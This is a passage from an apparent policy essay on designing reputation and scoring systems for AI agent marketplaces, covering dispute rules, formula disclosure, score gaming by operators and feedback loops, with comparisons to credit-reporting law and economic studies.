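Every dispute process needs a rule for what happens when nobody responds. In credit reporting, credit bureaus delete a disputed entry if the furnisher doesn't verify it. In ERC-8183, the customer gets the money back if the evaluator does nothing. These rules protect borrowers and customers, but they also give them a reason to hope that nobody responds.

Raters in an agent market will often not respond to disputes. The importer may have replaced the agent that wrote the rating, or may not care about a job from months ago. If silence removed the entry, an agent could improve its record by disputing every bad rating. An agent with 80 good jobs and 20 bad ones would raise its success rate from 80% to 89% (80 of 90) if half of the raters it disputed never answered. But if silence kept the entry, the competitor with three wallets could post its zeros, ignore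 any disputes, and the ratings would stay on the record.

Raters should supply their evidence when they post a rating, so that reviewers can decide a dispute without them. If a rater supplied no evidence and doesn't respond to the dispute, the rating should stop counting. This rule would currently leave ERC-8004 with almost no ratings that count, since Xiong and colleagues found hardly any entries with evidence attached. Positive ratings should need the same evidence as negative ones, because agents will dispute only the negative ones and unsupported praise would otherwise survive.

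The time limit for answering a dispute should be short, since companies tend to use whatever time they have. The credit bureaus have up to 60 days to answer a CFPB complaint, and in the latest months covered by the 2025 report, all three took more than 50 days on average. An agent can do thousands of jobs in that time. If the evidence is attached to the dispute, a week should be enough for most cases.

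### Marking and correcting every copy

Counting a disputed entry before the reviewers decide lets an attacker harm an honest agent for a week at a time, but excluding it lets a dishonest agent hide a bad rating by disputing it. The registry can instead publish both scores. The translation agent's would be 70 with the three disputed zeros and 80 without them. A customer with a small job might accept the higher score, while one with a large deposit at stake might wait for the ruling. The registry should stop marking an entry as disputed once the reviewers have ruled, or an agent that disputes everything will make the mark meaningless.

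Winning a dispute does little good if old copies of the entry remain in circulation. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a furnisher that finds an error must correct it with the other nationwide bureaus it reported to. A consumer can ask the bureau to notify anyone who received the report in the past six months, or in the past two years if it was for a job. A deleted entry may return only if the furnisher certifies that it is accurate, and the bureau must tell the consumer that it has returned. Even so, people complained to the CFPB in 2025 about debts that reappeared on their reports.

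Copies of agents' ratings will probably spread further than copies of credit reports, because anyone can download a public registry and calculate scores from it. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* keeps penalties with an agent's main identity, which stops cheats from escaping them, but a mistaken penalty would also follow an honest agent unless its reversal reached the main identity too. Each copy therefore needs a link to the original entry, and the registry needs to publish its corrections in a numbered list. Each scoring service would state the number of the latest correction it had applied, so customers could ignore any service that had fallen behind.

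A dispute process that corrects errors would meet two requirements:

1. Reviewers who have no tie to either side, and who earn the same whichever way they decide, rule on each dispute from the evidence by a published deadline. A claimant's first disputes are free, and an entry stops counting if its rater has supplied no evidence by the deadline. To test this, post 100 false bad ratings and 100 true ones about trial agents, attach realistic evidence to all of them, and have operators with empty wallets dispute all 200. At the same time, have a few other testers file 10,000 baseless disputes. The process passes if the reviewers remove at least 90 of the false ratings, keep at least 90 of the true ones and meet the deadline.
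2. Everyone who sees an entry, or a score that includes it, can see that it is in dispute, and a correction reaches every service that copied it. To test this, dispute a false rating that several scoring services have already copied, and win. The system passes if each service shows the dispute within an hour and drops the rating within a day of the ruling, and if the rating doesn't return when the services next update their copies.

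## How much of the scoring should be open?

Operators can dispute a score only if they know what lowered it. The translation agent's operator can find the competitor's three zeros because ERC-8004 publishes every entry on a ledger. If a customer had refused the agent because of a private score, the operator might never learn which entry to challenge.

A scoring system can separately disclose the data about an agent, the formula that turns the data into a score, the reasons for a particular decision, and how well past scores predicted what happened next.

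| | US credit scoring | ERC-8004, as scored by Quicknode | Experian's Agent Trust | AGTP-TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Open to the borrower and to companies with a permitted purpose | Open to everyone | Not published | The score travels with the agent, but the draft doesn't settle who sees the evidence |
| Formula | Main factors and rough weights published, exact formula secret | Published in full | Secret | The issuer's property, though the draft recommends publishing it |
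| Reasons | Required after a refusal | Anyone can work them out, but nobody sends a notice | No public commitment | Not required |
| Accuracy | Lenders test it, and borrowers rarely see the results | Not published | Not published | Not required |

FICO says payment history makes up about 35% of its score, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, and new credit and the mix of accounts 10% each. Because the score predicts a defined event, such as a payment becoming 90 days late, a lender can also check it against its own loans.

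None of the three agent systems publishes a comparable check. The nearest evidence for ERC-8004 is a study, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, which finds that agents with more blockchain activity tend to have better reputations. The study attributes this mainly to their having more chances to receive feedback, so it doesn't show that highly rated agents do better work. The nearest figure on Experian's product page is the estimated $19 billion in fraud losses that its identity and fraud services helped clients avoid in 2025, which doesn't measure how often Agent Trust blocks honest agents.

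The scores' accuracy is also the safest thing to publish. Telling customers that agents scoring above 90 complete 94% of their jobs successfully doesn't help anyone reach 90 by cheating.

### What a refused borrower learns

When a US lender refuses an application, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the applicant to know the specific reasons. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and up to four main factors that lowered it, or five if recent applications for credit are among them.

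Lenders usually take these factors from a list of reason codes. In a typical points-based model, a program compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants the lender barely approved. Suppose a borrower gets 45 points for card balances, compared with an average of 90, and 110 points for payment history, compared with an average of 135. The notice would list card balances first, because the borrower is 45 points below average on that factor and only 25 below on payment history.

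The regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act rejects "You did not reach our minimum score" as an insufficient reason, and it is useless to the borrower. "Your balances are too high compared with your credit limits" is useful because the borrower can check the balances, dispute them if they are wrong and pay them down if they are right. Some accurate reasons help only a little, since a borrower whose accounts are too new, for example, can only wait.

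For the translation agent, "trust score too low" would be just as useless. A useful notice might identify the six of its last 50 contracts that had a wrong delivery date and give the customer's limit of three. The operator could then fix the fault or dispute the entries.

Agents may need such notices more than borrowers do, because a borrower at least knows that the loan was refused. In *Reputation Is a Living Record of Trust*, Carter describes asking an AI agent for a shortlist of event suppliers. The agent silently dropped a firm that Carter had used for years, because of an average rating and an old article about a troubled project. Carter's company sells trust infrastructure, but the problem seems real, since the firm had no way to know it had lost the job.

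A customer's agent that compares 40 translators and picks one shouldn't have to notify the other 39. A notice makes sense when a customer excludes an agent because of its record, before comparing offers. Lenders generally have 30 days to respond to an application, but software can send the reasons with the refusal.

### Two European rulings

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with their explicit consent. Scoring companies could argue that they only supplied a number and made no such decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

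A lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it refused to list the factors and their weights, which it called a trade secret. It added that its clients made the decisions.

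The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. Under SCHUFA's reading, nobody would have owed the woman an explanation, because the bureau would have made no decision and the lender generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

Hood's AGTP-TRUST draft takes much the same position as SCHUFA, leaving every decision to whoever reads the score. But one common pattern he describes is to accept all requests from agents above a threshold, and a customer who does that is drawing strongly on the score.

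The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned how much a scoring company must explain. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which did not explain why she had failed. The information it sent her also showed that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment the operator had relied on.

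An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose the formula, her value for each factor, the ranges that earned the same value, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after. The CJEU instead required the company to explain clearly which personal data it used and how. One acceptable way may be to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. The company must also explain why the two assessments differed. The CJEU held that a complex formula or a description of every step isn't a good enough explanation, because people can't understand it.

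Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must show the secret to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with EU law. A company can still keep its formula from the public, but it can't refuse all explanation because the formula is secret.

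Both rulings protect individuals, so they give no rights to an agent that works for a company. They could apply to a consumer's shopping agent, because Experian links each agent to a verified person, and a low score could stop that person from buying something.

### Does a scoring company need a secret formula?

One argument for secrecy is that the formula is what the company sells. SCHUFA used to make this argument, but in March 2026 it introduced a score from 100 to 999 points with twelve published criteria. The old method used 250, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?* SCHUFA can publish its criteria safely because it collects data from more than 10,000 companies, and a competitor who copied the formula would still lack that data. The argument for secrecy is stronger for services that score ERC-8004 agents, because they all use the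 same public data and have little else to sell. They could still compete on measured accuracy, which customers can compare without seeing the formulas.

The other argument is that people will game an open formula. Carter predicts that a universal reputation score would produce a gaming industry within three months. But some ways of raising a score are exactly what customers want:

| Factor | A change that improves conduct | A change that improves only the number |
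|---|---|---|
| Card balances compared with limits | Owing less | Paying a few days before the bank reports to the bureau, then borrowing again |
| Number of different customers | Winning more customers | Opening more wallets |
| Accuracy on test contracts | Translating better | Memorising the test contracts |
| Speed | Using a faster server | Sending an instant but empty reply |

Publishing a scoring formula is harmless if the easiest way to raise the score is to do better work. Exams work like this because students know the syllabus and the marking scheme but not the questions. A registry can likewise publish how it marks test contracts and keep the contracts secret.

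Secrecy can also hide rules that punish good conduct. PwC Legal notes that SCHUFA's new score is a response to concerns that people used to lose points for comparing offers from several lenders.

Keeping a formula secret doesn't prevent gaming. FICO's exact formula was secret, yet brokers sold places on strangers' credit card accounts to people who wanted higher scores. A formula for scoring agents is harder to keep secret, because an operator can experiment on many trial agents, while a borrower has only one credit file to experiment with. If a score simply adds up twelve weighted factors, an operator can work out every weight from the scores of thirteen agents with suitably different records.

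Experiments on disclosed scoring rules are scarce. In a field experiment in Kenya, the economists Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight paid people according to how an algorithm classified their phone use. When people tried to manipulate their classification, rules that accounted for how easily they could change each behaviour did better than standard ones. This suggests that a registry could publish its formula if it gives little weight to anything an operator can easily fake.

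### An open formula put to the test

Quicknode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)* shows what can go wrong. None of the main blockchains has a validation registry so far, and without one the score is about 59% average rating, 24% the number of different raters divided by the number of ratings, and 18% the share of ratings that nobody has revoked. Quicknode added a filter against floods of identical fake praise after seeing about 1,500 wallets each post a single rating of 100. If an agent has at least 20 ratings that barely vary (a standard deviation below one point), the filter counts the average at a quarter of its value.

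The formula gives these scores, assuming that the agents have no other feedback and that many other agents receive ratings with the same tag:

| Ratings | Score |
|---|---|
| 19 ratings of 100 from 19 wallets | 100 |
| 20 ratings of 100 from 20 wallets | 56 |
| 20 ratings alternating between 97 and 100, from 20 wallets | 99 |
| 19 weekly tests by one monitoring company, each showing 99.9% uptime | 78 |
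| 20 such tests | 34 |

An operator who reads the page knows to stop at 19 fake ratings, or to vary them slightly. But they could have found the limit without the page by adding ratings to a trial agent one at a time until its score dropped, which would cost about five cents on Base.

The last two rows show an honest agent losing more than half its score for being reliably online. The formula also treats response times between 0 and 100 as marks out of 100. Raters usually give these times in milliseconds, so an agent that answers in 40 milliseconds gets a worse mark than one that takes 95. Quicknode's guide to the registry says the score penalises ratings from wallets with little history, but the published formula contains no such step. Outsiders can find and report these faults because the formula is public. If it were secret, attackers could still discover the filter, but honest operators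 would have little chance of understanding why their scores had fallen.

Quicknode handles disputes by letting anyone recalculate the score. It treats any mismatch as a bug, "not a disagreement on the score". An operator can therefore prove an arithmetic mistake but has no way to object to a bad rule.

Registries also need to explain changes to the formula. After SCHUFA introduced its new score, people complained to German consumer organisations that their ratings had dropped from "very good" or "excellent" to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient" although their finances had not changed, according to the organisations' national federation (vzbv, 2026). One person called the change neither transparent nor justified. If registries showed the old and new scores side by side, people could see how much of a drop came from the formula and how much from their own record.

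An open score is also of little use if the company making the decision uses a different one. SCHUFA said in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that only about 25% of the companies that bought its old industry scores had switched to the new one, and that it expected about 50% to have switched by the end of 2026. For now, a shop may refuse someone because of an old score even though that person can look up a clear new one. The Austrian woman had a similar problem.

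### One number or several?

Even an accurate and fully open score can mislead a customer if it averages different kinds of work, the problem that AgentReputation's separate cards address. Suppose two translation agents have the same overall record:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 144 of 150 correct (96%) | 132 of 150 correct (88%) |
| Contracts | 36 of 50 correct (72%) | 48 of 50 correct (96%) |
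| All jobs | 180 of 200 correct (90%) | 180 of 200 correct (90%) |

If a bad contract costs $2,000 on average, the importer should expect to lose $560 per contract with Agent A and $80 with Agent B. If a bad product description costs $5 to fix, Agent A is the better choice for descriptions, with an expected loss of 20 cents per job compared with 60 cents for Agent B. The difference in contracts is unlikely to be luck, since the plausible ranges for the success rate are about 58–83% for Agent A and 87–99% for Agent B.

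The risk of a job matters as well as its subject. A clumsy sentence and a wrong penalty clause might each count as one failure, so a customer with a lot at stake needs a separate rate for serious mistakes.

Quicknode's guide gives the example of a coding agent that scores 90 for quality and 40 for cost. The guide lists five common tags (quality, safety, cost, speed and accuracy), but only quality counts towards an agent's average rating. A customer could give an agent zero for safety without lowering that average.

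theCUBE Research proposes showing separate levels for identity, authority, conduct, control and recourse, so that a customer can set a minimum for each. This would help the importer avoid an untraceable agent, but it still wouldn't separate Agent A from Agent B, since both would have the same level for conduct. Hood's optional dimensions have the same limitation.

SCHUFA, by contrast, replaced six industry scores with one. A single score is easier to explain, and a person's record of paying a bank is probably a good predictor of whether they will pay a phone company. An agent's skill at translating product descriptions is a weaker predictor of its skill with contracts, as the example shows.

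Separate scores also mean thinner files, but a registry can reduce the problem by letting the overall record count as a few extra jobs:

*task score = (successes on this task + 10 × overall success rate) ÷ (jobs on this task + 10)*

Agent B's score for contracts is then (48 + 9) ÷ 60, or 95%. A third agent with an overall rate of 90% and only five contracts, all correct, gets (5 + 9) ÷ 15, or about 93%, instead of a perfect score. Ten is an arbitrary number of extra jobs, and a registry should pick whatever number best predicts agents' later work. Customers should also see how many jobs of the relevant kind the score is based on, because an agent with the same overall rate that has never translated a contract would still get 90%. The registry should define the categories, because an operator could invent a narrow one in which their agent happens to do well.

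### What to disclose, to whom and when

| What | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Entries about an agent | Its operator, and customers considering it | As soon as the registry accepts them |
| Factors and weights | Everyone | Before they take effect |
| Reasons for a refusal | The operator | With the refusal |
| Accuracy, by task and risk | Everyone | At regular intervals and after every change to the formula |
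| Test questions and the evidence used to detect fraud | Independent reviewers | Whenever they ask |

The last row follows the CJEU's approach to trade secrets. A notice that listed every sign of fraud would help cheats avoid detection. The operator would therefore learn only that the registry suspects fraud, and a reviewer would check the evidence.

For a scoring system, this comes to two requirements:

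1. Whoever excludes an agent because of its record tells the operator immediately which score and version they used, which entries lowered it most, and what change would have reversed the decision. To test this, build known faults into 100 trial agents, have customers refuse them, and show the notices to people who don't know the faults. The system passes if these people identify at least 90 of the faults, and if recalculating each score with the stated change reverses the refusal.
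2. A scoring service publishes its factors and weights, along with the success rate at each score level for each kind of work and level of risk. To test this, have an outsider recalculate a sample of scores and compare the published success rates with the agents' next 1,000 jobs. Then give two teams the same budget to raise a trial agent's score without improving its work, and show the formula to only one of them. The service passes if the scores match, the success rates fall within its stated margin of error, and the team with the formula does no better than the team without it.

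## How do scores change the behaviour they are meant to measure?

A scoring service can publish accurate success rates for every score and still treat some agents unfairly, because customers act on the scores. Suppose they stop giving good jobs to agents that score below 60. Those agents earn less, switch to cheaper models and do worse work, so the low scores turn out to be right. Researchers call a forecast that influences its own outcome a performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the subject, uses bank loans as its first example.

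### Three loops in credit reporting

A low score can raise the cost of a loan enough to cause the default it predicted. On a five-year loan of $10,000, the monthly payment is $193 at 6% interest and $254 at 18%, the rate a lender might charge someone with a low score. A borrower who can spare $220 a month will repay the loan at 6% and default at 18%. The survey suggests that lenders could predict the risk separately for each interest rate. The lender would know that this borrower can afford 6%, but it would still have to offer that rate to prevent the default.

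A lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that lending models learn about repayment only from people who got a loan, just as hiring models learn only about people who got the job. Lenders usually find out within months that they accepted a bad borrower and can tighten their rules, but refusing good borrowers gives them no evidence that they should loosen those rules.

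The third loop starts when other businesses use the same record. Someone who loses their job may miss a card payment, which damages their credit report. If employers read the report, the next job is harder to get, and if insurers read it, car insurance may cost more while they have no salary.

### What happened when bad marks disappeared

If bad marks do harm by themselves, people should do better once the marks disappear. US credit bureaus must remove a bankruptcy after ten years, regardless of the person's finances, so the removal works almost like an experiment. In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, Musto (2004) followed 44,353 people in Experian's files who had gone through Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which cancels most debts at once. When the bankruptcy disappeared, those whose scores were already close to average moved past 19% of the population, and their card limits rose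 by about $1,800. People with very low scores gained almost nothing.

Musto found that people's credit scores rose when the bankruptcy flag was removed from their credit reports, but lost that gain within a year. By 18 months, their scores were lower than their scores from before the removal had predicted. In the main sample, people who had lost the flag by April 1996 owed about $8,200 more by September 1997 than their earlier records predicted, and were more likely to be behind on a payment. If expensive credit had been causing their defaults, the new credit should have reduced them instead.

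Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2019), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, disagree with Musto about the long run. Bureaus remove Chapter 13 bankruptcies, in which people repay part of their debts over several years, after seven years instead of ten, so they could compare people who lost the flag at seven years with people who still had three years to wait. Among roughly 300,000 people, removal raised scores by 9 points at once, and card limits by $1,328 over three years, from an average of $2,784. They found no later damage. Their comparison is fairer because Musto measured the long-run effect mostly against people who had never gone bankrupt, and his data showed the exact month of removal for only 96 people who lost the flag.

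Neither study found that old bankruptcy flags cause defaults. Dobbie and colleagues also found that a past bankruptcy still helped predict missed payments after the flag was removed. People with a recently removed flag were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card in the next three years than others with the same earlier score. The average rate of falling behind among people who had never gone bankrupt was 19.3%.

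A bad mark can cut people off from credit even when it contains no information. Garmaise and Natividad (2017), in *Consumer Default, Credit Reporting, and Borrowing Constraints*, found such marks in Peru, where banks rate each borrower from 0 (normal) to 4 (loss). If a bank holding at least 20% of someone's debt gives a bad rating, the other banks must match it. Many Peruvians borrowed in both soles and dollars. Suppose 19% of someone's debt is a badly overdue dollar loan and the rest is a sol loan from another bank, in good order. If the dollar rises by 7%, the overdue loan passes 20% of the total and the other bank has to downgrade them too. A neighbour whose overdue loan was in soles and whose good loan was in dollars would keep the good rating.

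The researchers could detect the downgrade for about five months, but the unlucky borrowers received less credit for three years. The banks had enough information to see that the exchange rate was responsible. The borrowers responded sensibly by paying down their most troubled loans, but were still more likely to leave the credit market. For borrowers with the worst rating from every lender, Garmaise and Natividad attribute 25–65% of the later fall in borrowing to the rating itself. There is therefore strong evidence that a bad mark reduces access to credit, but only weak evidence that it causes more defaults.

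### Do bad marks cost people jobs?

Studies from Sweden and the United States reached different results. Sweden shortened the time that defaults stayed on credit reports, and *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2018) compares people whose defaults stayed on record for different periods. An extra year on record reduced employment by 3 percentage points and wages by $1,000. The fall in credit was only a quarter as large, so the record hurt people more at work than in borrowing.

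Dobbie and colleagues linked 3.5 million US bankruptcies to tax records and found that removing the bankruptcy flag from credit reports raised employment by about 0.2 percentage points after three years. They ruled out an effect larger than 0.4 points. They found no effect in 11 states that had restricted employers' use of credit reports.

Dobbie and colleagues explain the difference by the rarity of bad marks in Sweden, since an employer can learn more from a mark that few people have. In a 2008 survey, only 0.7% of Swedish households were behind on a loan other than a mortgage, while 20.8% of US households were late on some debt in 2007. The age of the marks may matter too, since most Swedish ones disappear after three years and the US bankruptcy flags were seven years old. The researchers also checked whether the flag predicts how someone does at work. Among people who started in similar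 jobs, those with a recently removed flag were about as likely as others to have the same job three years later. An employer would therefore lose nothing by ignoring old bankruptcies, and most US employers apparently did.

Deleting records also does harm, some of it to people who never had a bad mark. In 2012 Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people, about a fifth of all adults. The economists Andres Liberman, Christopher Neilson, Luis Opazo and Seth Zimmerman estimated how the deletion changed each borrower's apparent risk. Borrowers who now looked safer borrowed 11.8% more, and those who now looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less. Apparent risk rose most among poorer people who had never defaulted but had short credit histories. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%.

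Suppose 80 of 100 similar borrowers have never defaulted and have a 5% risk of doing so, while the other 20 have defaulted before and have a 30% risk. If a lender can't tell the two groups apart, it will price every loan for the average risk of 10%, so the 80 pay more and the 20 pay less than they would if the lender knew their histories.

US studies found the same pattern on a smaller scale. In 2017, credit bureaus dropped court judgments and other public records, except bankruptcies. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found that card limits rose by 6% for people whose records were removed, and their card debt rose too. Among people who had never had a record, credit shifted away from the parts of the market where records had been common. *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2022) found that removing bankruptcy flags helped people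 who had gone bankrupt substantially and reduced total welfare only modestly. Chile deleted recent defaults as well as old ones, which may explain why its losses look larger.

### One failed first job

Agents can get stuck more completely than borrowers. Suppose two new translation agents, C and D, each succeed on 90% of jobs, and each starts with one job. There is an 18% chance that exactly one of them fails. If D fails, C has a score of 100% and D has 0%. C's score will later settle near 90%, but it can't fall to zero because C already has one success. If customers always choose the agent with the higher score, D will never get another job.

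Customers lose nothing in this case because C is just as good as D. But if D's true success rate were 98%, choosing C would lead to eight extra failures in every 100 jobs, and nothing on the record would reveal it. D can't get the jobs that would reduce the noise in its thin file.

Suppose the marketplace instead sends 5% of jobs to whichever agent has the lower score, and D's true rate is again 90%. D overtakes C if it gets its first ten trial jobs right, which happens about a third of the time. The chance that D has been ahead at some point rises to about two thirds after 50 trial jobs. The marketplace can divide the work evenly even before D overtakes C, once both agents have done a reasonable number of jobs, unless the gap between their scores is too large to be luck. With 45 successes out of 51 against C's 855 out of 950, D would get half of the work.

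The cost of trials depends on how many of the agents are weak:

| Share of jobs used for trials | Jobs until one agent has done 20 trials | Extra failures per 1,000 jobs if that agent succeeds only 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 400 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 200 | 15 |

If 5% of jobs are trials worth $5 each, refunding the extra failures would cost less than four cents per job across the marketplace. Each customer would still prefer that others did the testing, so the marketplace should assign the trials, tell the customers and pay the refunds. It should also limit trials per operator, or someone could register a hundred agents and collect trial work for all of them. Waits grow with the number of newcomers, since at 5% the marketplace would need 40,000 jobs to give 100 agents 20 trials each. It could shorten the wait by giving newcomers test contracts of its own.

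Newcomers may also have to offer discounts, which help discourage cheats from returning under new names. But a discount doesn't help D if customers rule D out before they compare prices.

### How AI buyers choose

Human customers have different tastes, and some will try D because they like its website or a friend recommended it. AI buyers may be less varied. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, built a simulated market where AI assistants bought meals or hired contractors from businesses represented by AI agents. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The assistants could search, ask questions, receive proposals and pay.

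Every model favoured the first proposal it received, accepting it 60–100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first proposal in some conditions. The least biased result came from GPT-4.1, which chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time when hiring contractors. The order of the search results had little effect on the leading models' choices, so a business gained more by answering quickly than by appearing first on the list.

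Most assistants also contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. As the number of search results grew from three to 100, the customers' total benefit after paying fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business, but Bansal and colleagues found that contacting more businesses did not lead to better purchases.

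This market had no ratings and no repeat business. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may be less likely to accept the first proposal they receive. If they aren't, a good newcomer that replies a second late could miss its chance to build a record. A marketplace can remove the advantage of replying first by collecting proposals for, say, ten seconds and showing them together in random order.

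*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a market with ratings in which AI agents chose freight carriers over many days. In every experiment, the agents concentrated on a single carrier from the first day. The carriers had no history yet, so the ratings can't have caused this. The agents shared the same preferences. Showing them more carriers raised the average concentration from 0.26 to 0.43. Giving them the carriers' true quality instead of estimated ratings made no difference, which suggests that more accurate scores would not solve the problem.

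Capacity limits did help. Once the favourite carrier was full, extra orders went elsewhere within days, and unrated newcomers got work. Telling shippers how much capacity each carrier had left lowered concentration by 0.15 and doubled their gains. Agent markets can't count on favourites filling up, because an operator can make a thousand copies of a popular translation agent in a minute. They need to reserve some work for trials of newcomers.

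Some reputation systems at least distinguish an untested agent from a bad one. *Anduin* (2026), a proposal for agent marketplaces, recommends sellers to a customer based on payments from other buyers who use some of the same sellers. A new seller has no rating until one of those buyers hires it. This is fairer than a low starting score, but a buyer that sorts by rating would still pass over the seller. Most agents on Ethereum are in this position.

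### A loop built on purpose

*AgentCity* uses such a loop deliberately. Agents compete for tasks, their reputation helps to decide who wins, and the results update their reputation. Agents that do good work get more of it, and poor performers lose tasks over time even without human intervention. The design takes its formula from an earlier system in which 20 agents came to specialise in different tasks. Specialisation is useful if it reflects the agents' skills. But if D had failed its first legal contract by bad luck and then received only product descriptions, it would also look like a specialist.

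The formula is an exponential moving average, which gives recent results more weight and lets old ones fade. In an illustrative version,

*new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest result*

with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If C and D both start at 0.90, a success takes C to 0.91 and a failure takes D to 0.81. D needs seven successes in a row to get back above 0.90. If work goes to the highest score, D can't even begin. If the marketplace divides work in proportion to the scores, D still gets 47% of it. Smoothing the score therefore makes little difference unless the marketplace also smooths the way it hands out jobs.

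*AgentCity* has two useful safeguards. Only people can change the smoothing rate and the thresholds for freezing, so agents can't vote to soften the rules they are judged by. Software can also halt a suspicious job at once, while the agent's reputation changes gradually.

A marketplace may demand a larger stake from an agent with a low score. Gatta and colleagues found that honest agents put in less effort as the stake rises, so, as in the loan example, the precaution could make the agent's work worse.

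### A thousand customers leave in the same minute

Suppose the translation agent has 1,000 regular customers who all use the same scoring service and accept only agents that score 85 or more. A coding error lowers its score from 90 to 84. Within a minute, every customer's agent reads the new score and moves to the next translator on the list. If that translator can't handle the extra work, it misses deadlines, its score falls, and the customers move on again.

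Equifax issued wrong scores for about three weeks in 2022, but the harm was spread over separate lenders and applications. AI customers can all act on the same error before anyone notices it. They may also be slow to return to a translator after its score is corrected, because its replacement has been building a record in the meantime. Similarly, a downgrade of a few months left Peruvian borrowers with reduced credit for three years. Peru's 20% rule also resembles a shared score, because it made one bank's opinion of a borrower apply at every bank.

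*Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that people's trust in automated systems is fragile and that they withdraw it quickly after an unexpected error. Customers that are themselves software might withdraw trust even faster, but they can follow rules designed to keep them from all leaving at once.

One such rule lets customers set their own thresholds according to how much they have at stake. If the translation agent's customers have thresholds spread evenly between 70 and 90, it loses about 30% of them, instead of all, when its score falls from 90 to 84. Customers can also check scores from two services that calculate them separately before dropping an agent, so that a fault at one service isn't enough to make them leave.

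The hardest case is an agent that an attacker really has taken over, because waiting for a second check gives the attacker more time. Customers can limit their losses by sending smaller jobs before they stop sending any. If 1,000 customers immediately cap jobs at $5 and each sends one more, they can lose at most $5,000, and escrow could protect most of that. If a check clears the agent, it still has its customers. Most flagged agents would be cleared, since 85% of them were honest in the earlier example about warning flags.

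Scores sometimes fall suddenly for a reason that many agents share, such as a model provider's outage that makes thousands of them miss deadlines in the same hour. Credit reporting faces a similar problem when natural disasters affect borrowers. The US credit industry has a voluntary system of relief for these borrowers, and *Disaster Flags* (2025) examines whether missed payments during a disaster are informative and whether credit reports should hide them. A late translation during an outage is still some evidence about the operator, since a more careful one might have had a second provider. But it is weaker evidence than a late translation on an ordinary day, so the registry should label such entries and scoring services should give them less weight.

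### How long should a bad mark last?

Credit bureaus remove most bad marks after a fixed period. Dobbie and colleagues put this period at three years in Sweden, six in Britain and Canada, and fifteen in Brazil. Nobody seems to have derived these periods from evidence. A registry could do better by hiding all entries older than a certain age and checking whether its predictions get worse. If they don't, it can delete those entries.

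Between one job and the next, old entries can also fade. Suppose a scoring service starts every agent with ten imaginary jobs at the marketplace's average success rate of 90%, and halves the weight of real entries every month. D's single failure then affects its score as follows:

| Time since the failure | D's score if it gets no more work |
|---|---|
| Same day | 82% |
| One month | 86% |
| Two months | 88% |
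| Three months | 89% |

A customer who requires 85% would consider D again after a month. The halving time used here is arbitrary and should instead come from the same kind of test.

Marks for theft have to last much longer, because the operator can wait for them to expire. In the earlier example of a $2,000 theft, the operator would lose only about $530 if the mark stopped mattering after six months. The mark should therefore stay until the operator has repaid the victim, and for years after that. Erasing marks too early also harms honest agents, as it harmed Chileans who had never defaulted. If customers can't tell newcomers from agents whose marks were erased, they will trust all of them less.

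Limits on reuse can also be based on evidence. An insurer, a payment company and a firm that rents out computing time might all want to read the translation agent's score. Its late deliveries probably help predict more late deliveries, but may not help predict whether it will pay its bills. Each new user can compare predictions made with and without the score, as Dobbie and colleagues did with the hidden flags, and stop using it if it doesn't improve them. Nobody can stop an insurer from reading entries on a public blockchain, but scoring services can state which decisions they have tested a score for, and marketplaces can refuse to work with companies that use it for other decisions.

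Two requirements would keep these loops in check:

1. An agent that works as well as its competitors gets enough jobs to prove it after an early failure, and ordinary bad marks expire once they stop improving predictions. To test this, enter 100 pairs of equally good trial agents and make one agent in each pair fail its first job. Add 100 pairs in which one agent really is weak, succeeding 75% of the time instead of 90%. The marketplace passes if, after 2,000 jobs per pair, the unlucky agents are getting at least 40% of the new work and the weak ones no more than 10%, and if adding the expired marks back would not make the scores more accurate.
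2. Companies use a score only for decisions it has been shown to predict, and one wrong score can't cost an agent most of its customers. To test this, compare each company's predictions with and without the score. Then publish a false low score for a trial agent with 1,000 customers, and correct it a day later. The system passes if every company that uses the score predicts better with it, if large jobs stop at once but at least two thirds of the customers keep sending small ones, and if the agent's business is back to normal within a week of the correction.

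## Who should run the records, and who can hold them to account?

A registry that reviews disputes properly and reserves work for newcomers spends money on agents that may not be its customers. Whether it keeps doing this depends on who pays it and who can punish it.
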